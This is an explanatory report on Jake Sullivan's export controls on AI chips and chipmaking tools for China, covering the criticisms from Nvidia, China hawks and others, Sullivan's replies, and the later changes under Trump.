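# Criticisms of Jake Sullivan's AI and technology policy toward China, and his replies

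## What Sullivan's policy was

Jake Sullivan was Joe Biden's National Security Adviser, the president's chief aide on foreign and defence policy, from January 2021 to January 2025. In that post he became the leading public advocate of a policy to deny China the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The policy works through export controls, government rules that forbid selling a listed item abroad or require a licence to do so. Chip companies, China hawks and advocates of AI safety have all attacked it, often for opposite reasons.

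Sullivan had earlier advised Biden during Biden's vice-presidency and held a senior post at the State Department under Hillary Clinton. He now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, he said he came into office believing that China was determined to overtake the United States as the leading economic, technological, military and diplomatic power, and that the two countries would have to live alongside each other however that contest went. His aim, which he calls managed competition, was to compete hard while maintaining enough diplomacy to avoid conflict and allow work on shared problems, including the risks of AI.

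### The lead and the yard

On 16 September 2022 Sullivan spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that works on technology and national security. Most of the speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), dealt with public investment, scientific talent and alliances, but the lines people remember came from a short passage on export controls. He said that Washington had long used a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but that it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, which process and store data.

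A generation here is one round of chip design. Under a sliding scale, the best chip that China may buy improves whenever American chips improve, so the gap between what American and Chinese buyers can get stays roughly constant. Without the scale, the best permitted chip stays the same and the gap widens with every new American design. Sullivan did not say how large a lead would be enough. He also cited the controls that the United States and its allies had put on Russia that year as evidence that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries", which is a larger ambition than staying ahead.

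Sullivan took up his other phrase, "small yard, high fence", on 12 October 2022, five days after the first big chip rule. In a speech at Georgetown University, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that people at think tanks and universities had talked about the idea for years and that the administration was now putting it into practice. The yard is the set of technologies that the government restricts, and the height of the fence is how strictly it restricts them. He said that "chokepoints for foundational technologies" had to be inside the yard.

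Sullivan defined the yard most fully in the 2026 interview. It covered technologies "with deep national security applications", which he said the United States should not sell to China or other competitors in case they use them against America or its allies. In semiconductors, that meant high-end chipmaking tools and the high-end graphics processors (GPUs) that matter for training frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. Ordinary commerce was outside the yard. Sullivan told The Wire China that he did not want to decouple the two economies, and that American firms could still sell China many kinds of chips for gaming, electronics and other commercial uses.

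The interviewer, Bob Davis, told him that this seemed quite different from seeking as large a lead as possible. Sullivan replied that even before ChatGPT his team had been convinced that AI would transform "basically everything", and that compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, was central to an advantage in it. So the theory was "don't just go one generation behind" in what America was prepared to sell. On this account, a government can hold both aims without contradiction, because "small yard" limits how many technologies it restricts, while "as large of a lead as possible" is about how far behind China should be in those few, with no upper limit. But neither phrase includes a number, so officials had to decide chip by chip what to restrict.

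Sullivan said the small yard was also partly a message to Beijing that Washington could escalate and was choosing not to, so China should be careful how sharply it retaliated. He credits that restraint for China's mild first response, restrictions on metals such as gallium and germanium that he calls "quite manageable".

Sullivan told The Wire China that his policy would not have allowed the sale to China of the H200, a data-centre processor from the American chip designer Nvidia. "That chip should be inside the yard," he said, because it relieves China's biggest constraint in frontier AI, the shortage of compute. The H200 is a commercial product and its would-be Chinese buyers are mostly internet companies, so his answer implies that the ability to train frontier models is enough to put a chip inside the yard, even without a military customer. It also implies that an older chip can be inside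 the yard. Nvidia was already shipping a newer generation by the time President Donald Trump agreed to sell the H200, in December 2025, so the old sliding scale might well have let it through.

### Why chips, and how American rules reach foreign factories

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but those are hard to stop at a border. Advanced chips are physical goods, and a frontier model takes thousands of them. Very few companies can make these chips or the equipment to produce them, and nearly all are in the United States or allied countries. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the supply chain. The American companies Nvidia and AMD lead in AI processors, and Synopsys and Cadence, also American, lead in chip design software. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print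 circuits onto silicon, and three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of the other equipment. The Biden administration could therefore restrict the chips, the tools for making them and the components for those tools, so that China could not easily replace the restricted products with its own.

Many of these goods never pass through the United States. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that suppliers may not sell American goods to without a licence. The listing achieved little; Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China, for a 2025 history of the controls, that suppliers said their goods were not US exports because they did not ship from the United States.

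The administration's answer, in 2020, was the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere in the world if their production relied on American technology, software or equipment. For example, when the chip manufacturer TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, no part of the sale passes through the United States. But TSMC's factory uses American machines, so the company needs a licence from Washington if the rule covers that customer or that type of chip. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on some American equipment, so the rule's reach is very wide. The Biden team planned to apply it to China's whole advanced-chip sector, but used it first against Russia, after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan had asked at a Christmas party a few weeks earlier why a measure meant for China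 should not also apply to Russia.

### The four rules

Biden approved the China controls in early 2022. Former officials told The Wire China that the team wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100, a powerful new processor that Nvidia was about to mass-produce. In August the government privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

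The general rule followed on 7 October 2022. It restricted sales to China of high-performance AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Licence applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them unless given a strong reason not to. The foreign direct product rule stopped companies in other countries from supplying the restricted goods instead.

In **October 2023** the Commerce Department changed the technical thresholds to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fall just under the old limits. It also extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China and, by the count in CSIS's guide, to 43 more countries.

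The December 2024 rule extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor from sitting idle. Commerce also put 140 more companies on the Entity List and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment made abroad, though it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

The last rule, in **January 2025**, was of another kind. The first three dealt mainly with China, whereas the AI diffusion rule would have governed sales of advanced AI chips to the whole world. Officials had come to worry about diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through smuggling, shell companies or third countries, and in particular about purchases through the Gulf states. The rule sorted countries into three groups:

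- Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed shut out.
- Everyone else, well over a hundred countries, got a national cap of roughly 50,000 chips of the H100 class through 2027.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. A company that met American security standards could apply for trusted status, which let it buy more than the cap allowed. The big American cloud firms could build data centres abroad if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it.

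Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, told The Wire China that having more American chips in the world makes it likelier that some end up in China, but restricting them more tightly leaves more room for Chinese suppliers. The caps were an attempt to balance these risks. Nvidia denounced the rule at once. Most of the rule's requirements were to take effect in May 2025, four months after Biden left office.

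### Whose policy it was

Sullivan says he does not use the phrase "Sullivan doctrine", and the policy was partly the work of others. He credits the first Trump administration with pioneering the method when it pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Much of the intellectual work took place outside government, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress that recommended chip controls in 2021. Several people who did that work then joined the Biden administration, including Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan, Jason Matheny, Chris McGuire and Tarun Chhabra.

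Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022), the transcript of a public conversation with Chhabra, lists him as Senior Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council, the White House staff that Sullivan ran. Several former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls and the person who brought the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments into line. Biden told the team to "use a scalpel" on the chip rules, and to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

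The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, did the legal drafting. Commerce did not always agree with the White House. Before the 2023 rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip much like the A800, but the other agencies and the White House rejected the idea. She favoured other parts of the tightening and later led the effort to win allies' support.

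Sullivan set the policy's stated aim and gave his staff the backing they needed to turn their ideas into rules. He also did some of the diplomacy himself, hosting his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington in January 2023. By the end of that month, both governments had agreed to impose their own controls. Most of this inside account comes from former officials, many of them anonymous and some with a stake in how the policy looks, but they agree on the outline. It is fair to hold Sullivan responsible for the goal and the general design, but several agencies worked out the specific thresholds and the timing of individual rules.

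### What came after him

Sullivan expected the second Trump administration to keep the chip controls, and was surprised when it "moved in the other direction". It dropped the diffusion rule first. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the rule had to be repealed. Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule, before its main requirements took effect.

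Nvidia had built a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, and AMD its comparable MI308, if the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. It was slow to put that arrangement into law, and BIS approved some H20 licences that let Nvidia ship without paying.

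Allowing H200 sales was a bigger step, because the H200 is a far more powerful chip than the H20. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to security conditions. The government collects its share through a 25 per cent tariff, which applies when Nvidia brings the chips into the United States from TSMC in Taiwan before sending them to China. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

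Deliveries followed, but late and in modest numbers. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

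On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the quarter to 25 October, but that it had stopped shipping them and its forecast included none. She gave no reason. AsiaOne also cites a Reuters estimate that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Either most of that stock falls outside the sales Kress reported or the estimate is too high.

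In the same week, the administration tightened the controls elsewhere. BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access, which is the use over a network of controlled chips in another country's data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that a data centre abroad needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November. Citing diversion, BIS also used it to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The diffusion rule would have capped sales to all five countries.

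## The objection that controls hurt American firms and helped China's chip industry

### Lost sales

Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule in January 2025, with days left in Biden's term. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had "drafted in secret", according to The Wire China. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that the export controls as a whole had been "a failure". Later that year the company said they had cost the American public billions of dollars in tax revenue and had "enriched Huawei". (Huang resigned in November 2026 but was chief executive again when he testified to the Senate on 3 December, according to McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*)

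The three big American equipment makers made a narrower complaint, that the rules put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. This had some merit, because Japan and the Netherlands adopted weaker controls than the United States did.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and other critics complained that the small yard kept growing. Measured by the number of technologies controlled, as Sullivan defined it, the yard grew modestly, and high-bandwidth memory was the main addition to the hardware list after 2022. But by January 2025 the controls applied to dozens of countries that nobody regarded as adversaries, and a company that needs a licence to sell in Malaysia bears that burden however few technologies are on the list. The criticism is strong when applied to the diffusion rule and weaker when applied to the October 2023 update, which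 mostly caught chips Nvidia had designed to work around the earlier limits. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more say over where it fell if it had taken a different approach.

Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but its sales elsewhere grew faster, so China's share of its revenue fell from 21 per cent to 13 per cent. Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, so the newer figures in *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, and in its August 2026 quarterly report are not directly comparable with these.

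| Period | Revenue from China-based customers | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

The new method is also imperfect, because it counts a Chinese server maker's orders as Chinese even if the machines end up in Europe. But it shows that sales to China-based customers doubled in Biden's last full year and fell only in the year to January 2026, when the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 for three months. Biden's officials cannot entirely disown that step, since they told The Wire China that they would eventually have banned the chip themselves.

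In 2026 the main obstacle to Nvidia's chip sales in China was the Chinese government. Nvidia told investors in its August report that it had American licences for small amounts of the H200, that the Chinese government had restricted the sales, and that it had taken a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. It had also been unable to pass on any of the 25 per cent tariff to customers. In the following quarter the licensed chips brought in the $2.4 billion that Kress reported, about 2 per cent of revenue. Nvidia announced total revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter, up 103 per cent on the year before.

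Sullivan points to this kind of growth in his reply. In a January 2026 interview with The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he recalled that Nvidia had warned in 2022 that it would lose a lot of money. He said its market value was under $400 billion then and in the trillions three years later, with the controls in place throughout. He attributes this to demand outside China, which he says is so great that American firms do not need the Chinese market to earn good returns.

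That refutes any claim that the controls crippled Nvidia, but it doesn't show what Nvidia would have earned without them, because a firm can do well overall while losing sales in one market. In August 2025, Huang suggested that China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there (Fortune, 2025). China-based customers actually spent $19.7 billion, so the shortfall would be about $30 billion. Huang has a strong incentive to give a high figure, but even a third of that shortfall, about $10 billion, would be a substantial loss.

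Other customers are probably offsetting some of that loss, at least for now. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August 2026, and Huang said that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher", according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). When a company cannot make enough chips to meet demand, it sells much of what would have gone to China to other buyers. This defence weakens if supply catches up with demand. It also does little for the equipment makers, because Nvidia's share price does not reflect how they are doing.

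Sullivan partly concedes the long-run point. He told The Verge that Nvidia faces new competition from chips designed by Google and Amazon and may want Chinese customers to replace those it could lose at home. "I see that logic," he said, but he doubted the strategy would work for Nvidia and was certain it would not work for the United States.

### The self-reliance argument

Huang's more serious charge is that the controls created a competitor, a risk that Biden's officials had already weighed in the diffusion rule. The argument needs four things to be true:

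1. Without the controls, China would have gone on buying American chips.
2. The controls caused China's push for self-reliance, its aim of making its own advanced chips.
3. Those chips will become good and plentiful enough to compete in other countries.
4. The compute that the controls deny China in the meantime is not worth that price.

Chinese companies wanted to keep buying American chips. They spent more on Nvidia's products each year until 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent took H200s when they could get them. The Chinese government has been less keen. Rhodium Group's analysis *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. If the controls were the main reason for that push, relaxing them should have eased it, but Beijing held back imports.

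This weakens Nvidia's case but isn't conclusive. By 2026 Washington had been cutting off and restoring supplies for more than three years, and without that experience Beijing might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia.

Sullivan thinks the dependence would have ended anyway. He told The Verge that foreign firms enter China for short-term profits, Chinese firms learn from them through technology transfer, theft or "just brutal competition", and the foreign firms eventually get squeezed out. His example is electric cars, where Tesla hoped a foothold would win it a billion customers. His word for the outcome, "evicting", is too strong for Tesla, which was still building and selling hundreds of thousands of cars a year in China in 2025. The parallel with chips is also loose, because Tesla built a factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers, whereas Nvidia sells finished processors made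 in Taiwan, and a buyer learns much less from them about how to manufacture them. The example does support the modest point that access to the Chinese market today doesn't guarantee access in ten years.

Sullivan says that China's leaders declared their intention to end dependence on American chips long before the controls. He is right that the effort began before the controls did. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and followed it with the Made in China 2025 plan a year later.

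Sullivan's reply barely addresses whether the controls sped up the growth of China's chip industry. Before 2022 a Chinese internet company had little reason to choose a Huawei processor over a better one from Nvidia with more mature software. Once the Nvidia processor was illegal, Huawei had guaranteed customers, who brought revenue and engineers who would find the faults in its software. The restrictions on chipmaking tools work the other way, because they limit how many processors Huawei's manufacturers can produce and how advanced those can be. Export controls surely did raise demand for Chinese processors, and some of that effect predates Sullivan, since the first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Whether it outweighs the limits on supply depends on how well the tool controls work.

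Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, makes the opposite argument. She told The Wire China that selling China the H20 provided "a bridge" between its present shortage of advanced AI chips and its long-term goal of self-reliance. In her view, American sales help Chinese AI companies through the years when Huawei cannot supply them, and Beijing keeps building its own industry regardless. Beijing's response to the H200 only partly fits this view, because it kept building its industry but declined many of the chips.

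Even Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, doubted how much the controls could do. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she said in December 2024, the same month her department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. She was also pressing allies hard to close the gaps, and said that month that she had to make sure China couldn't "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". The two positions are consistent if she thought controls could delay China but not stop it. Her remark is a reason to doubt that "as large of a lead as possible" would last indefinitely, but it is not an objection to using controls to buy time.

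### Huawei's chips

China's chip output has been far smaller than fears of Chinese chips taking over foreign markets would suggest. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. ByteDance and Tencent alone later received American licences for that many H200s. Lutnick's colleague David Sacks disagreed, and criticised Biden's team for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. Later evidence supports Lutnick. Sullivan put China's output in October 2026 at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

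The quality of Chinese chips is harder to judge. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that Huawei's best single chip was still a generation behind America's and that the company made up for this by linking many chips together. That works well enough in China, where Sullivan says power is not the main constraint, but it is less attractive to a foreign buyer who pays a lot for electricity and can get Nvidia's chips instead.

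But Chinese chips can now support serious models. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a February 2026 commentary, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built its open model GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips, and that the model coded about as well as American products and was much cheaper. This is the best single piece of evidence that China is becoming more self-reliant, though it doesn't show that Huawei, which made the chips, can supply everyone who wants to train such a model.

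Rhodium Group has tried to estimate what different American policies would do to the balance by 2030. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and gives these ratios:

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with remote access through American cloud firms | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
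| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Critics of the controls believe that strictness makes rapid growth in Chinese chip production more likely. Even if strict controls guaranteed fast growth and loose ones guaranteed slow growth, the American advantage in compute would be five to one either way. If the effect is any weaker, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead than loose enforcement would. On these estimates, the self-reliance argument fails as an argument about the balance of compute, at least until 2030.

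The objection may still hold as an argument about markets. If Huawei grows quickly while the controls limit American competition in China, it could start exporting in earnest in the 2030s, which would hurt Nvidia abroad as well as in China. Nvidia described one way this could happen in its August filing: demand for its products could fall if popular open models run mainly on competitors' platforms. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and developers who adopt them might eventually find it convenient to adopt the hardware their makers tuned them for.

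Sullivan worries about the same foreign customers but draws the opposite conclusion. He told The Verge that before the H200 decision, Chinese companies struggled to build data centres overseas because China could not produce enough chips. With American processors, Tencent and Alibaba could serve Chinese models to the rest of the world. Nvidia would sell more chips, but American AI companies would face stronger competition.

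### DeepSeek as a test

Critics and defenders of the controls both cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and anyone could download its weights. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

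DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model it released in December 2024. In V3's technical report, the company wrote that it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million. That sum covered the final training run but not earlier research and experiments. The H800, which was legal to sell to China until October 2023, had slower links to other chips than the H100, so DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work to keep the chips calculating while data moved between them.

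Critics of the controls concluded from this that China had come close to the frontier despite the rules and with little compute, and that the shortage had apparently taught its engineers to be efficient. If so, the controls had failed in their main purpose and had also made Chinese developers stronger competitors.

Sullivan told The Verge that the Chinese government had hyped the release to persuade the West that resistance was futile. As evidence, he said that DeepSeek's chief executive had repeatedly named chips as the company's main constraint. The chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, six months before R1, that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had no obvious reason to flatter Washington, although a founder who wants more chips may exaggerate how much he needs them.

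The critics' case is weaker still because DeepSeek trained V3 on American chips, so its success could not show that China was able to do without them. DeepSeek's efficient methods were also public, so American companies with many more processors could use them too. DeepSeek did refute the idea that a large advantage in compute automatically produces a large advantage in models. Sullivan's answer does not address this point, since Liang's company can be short of chips and still be close behind its American competitors.

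DeepSeek later made a similar admission in its report on V3.2, a model from December 2025. It attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with the leading closed models, to having used less computation in training. By late 2026 the pressure on Chinese developers seemed to be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that they could fall up to nine months behind. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cited a forecast from CNBC that the gap could widen through 2027.

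Besides chips, both accounts cite American efforts to stop distillation as a cause. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If Chinese companies have been keeping up partly through distillation, the present gap understates how much the chip shortage hurts them, and export controls would not be the only cause of a wider gap in 2027.

### What the denied compute is worth

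Sullivan said at a Harvard forum in October 2026 that the American lead "nets out to probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", and he credited it largely to access to advanced chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, agreed that the United States was ahead on frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

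A six-month lead is modest, given that Rhodium Group estimates American firms have several times as much compute as Chinese firms. Sullivan can reasonably say that the lead would be shorter, or gone, without the controls. He has been careful not to claim more, telling The Wire China in March 2026 that the controls were working to give America "a huge advantage" in the most important input, but that how this would translate into a lasting lead in AI was "yet to be fully written".

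Whether six months justifies the cost depends on how AI develops in that time. In a January 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman ask whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning systems that far surpass people at all cognitive tasks, or level off for a long time. They argue that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals could not quickly imitate it, and the United States should tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

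Brookings accepted that a blockade could make sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it, because a delay of a few years might then give the United States a permanent advantage. But scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and compute, seemed to Brookings to have "hit a wall", and models were becoming interchangeable commodities that competed on price and ease of use. On that view, the controls were shutting American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market to protect a lead that would not matter much.

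Progress at the frontier of AI sped up during 2026, and by December policymakers in Washington were arguing about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group judges that models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but may be getting close. By Brookings' own reasoning, these developments make strict controls easier to defend than they were in February.

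It does not prove that superintelligence is imminent, and Huang and others regard self-improvement as another step in normal development. But strict controls can be worthwhile without superintelligence. If AI improves slowly, China can match a six-month-old American model before the gap in capability matters much. The faster AI improves, the more a new model can do that its six-month-old predecessor could not, and the greater the benefit of the controls relative to Nvidia's lost sales.

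## The objection that the controls leaked and came too slowly

China hawks in Congress and think tanks share Sullivan's aim but criticize how the controls were carried out. They say BIS set technical limits that companies could design around, enforced them weakly, and took years to correct its mistakes. If they are right, American firms lost sales in China while Chinese developers still got much of the compute they wanted.

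### Limits that companies could design around

The October 2022 rule restricted an AI chip only if it reached limits on both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. The processing limit was a score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The link limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so officials expected slow links to make a big cluster much less useful.

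Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both limits. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which it could legally sell to China. The A800 had the same processing power as the A100, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also made a version of the more powerful H100 with slower links that it could sell there.

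| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H800 had more than three times the processing power the rule was supposed to block, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s. CSIS argues that BIS relied too much on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after sale, and that it underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips.

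In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a data-centre chip. It also set lower limits, down to 1,600, for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the limit of 2,400 that applied to a chip of its density. The 2023 rules worked much better than the first ones, since the H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. But it has faster memory than the H100, which helps when a trained model is answering users.

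Disagreement inside the administration helps explain why the correction took a year. Four former officials told The Wire China that agencies argued for months about how powerful a chip China should be able to buy. In that dispute, Raimondo failed to win approval for a near-copy of the A800. Two months after the new rule, by which time Nvidia had sold the A800 for most of a year, she warned chip designers that if they built a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

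Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told The Wire China that drawing the line was "a fraught process". She said officials "did the best we could with the information we had" and had to keep updating the rules as that information changed. This is a fair defence of the 2022 limits, which BIS wrote before ChatGPT came out and with little evidence about how Chinese developers would adapt. But Nvidia had been open about what the A800 could do, so the defence is poor for the following year.

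The limits on chipmaking had similar gaps. BIS wanted to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, where a smaller number means a more advanced process. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC had made it with older lithography machines by printing each complex pattern in several passes. CSIS also describes two SMIC factories, one for advanced chips and one for older chips, connected by an overhead track that could carry wafers between them. Equipment that SMIC bought legally for the older factory could therefore process wafers for the advanced one.

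### Weak enforcement

In 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of BIS in which the committee accused the agency of "too often" putting the commercial interests of individual companies before national security. Commerce's position on the A800 fits that description, and so does the success of the three big American equipment makers. According to a person who knew of their discussions with the administration, they convinced many officials that narrow rules would be enough and went on doing "a ton of business in China". But Commerce lost the argument over the A800, so the accusation fits the agency better than it fits the administration as a whole.

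BIS was also small. Alan Estevez, who led it under Biden, told The Wire China in 2026 that its 175 or so federal officers could not stop a chip made outside the United States from going legally to one country and then illegally to another. It had two enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. Estevez called that "certainly not enough", but said officers needed to catch the chips before they got that far.

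The biggest known failure under Biden involved Huawei's AI processors rather than Nvidia's chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a processor made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI products, although TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose chip matched the one TechInsights had found. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these silicon dies. That would be enough in principle for a million of Huawei's next processors, which use two dies each. Chinese factories would need five years to make a million processors at Lutnick's estimate of 200,000 advanced chips a year.

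BIS responded with a rule that increased scrutiny of chip factories. The foreign direct product rule had given Washington authority over TSMC's sales, but that authority was of little use if TSMC did not know who its real customer was.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because its researchers worked from reported cases and had to make assumptions about how many went unreported.

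Criminal cases provide firmer evidence but cover only what investigators have found. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said prosecutors had charged 17 people over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, in six investigations since Trump returned to office. Some of the chips may have left the United States or its allies under Biden, so the total is hard to divide between the two presidents. Singapore has charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At the usual eight processors each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips.

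Estevez doubts that smuggling can supply the volume China needs. "A little drip here, a little drip there," he said. If the middle estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 is roughly right, "drip" understates the volume, because that is more than American licences later allowed ByteDance to buy. But he has a point that scattered lots are less useful than one large purchase for training a frontier model.

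Sullivan also judges the controls by a modest standard. He said they were meant to slow China down, and that officials knew "there would not be a huge gap" and that the effect would fade. Leaky controls can meet that standard, but they are harder to reconcile with the goal of "as large of a lead as possible".

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). American investigators suspect some of those chips reached China but have not proved it.

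Biden's Commerce Department opened the investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. Under Trump, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open when Liang (2026) reported on the case on 24 November in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

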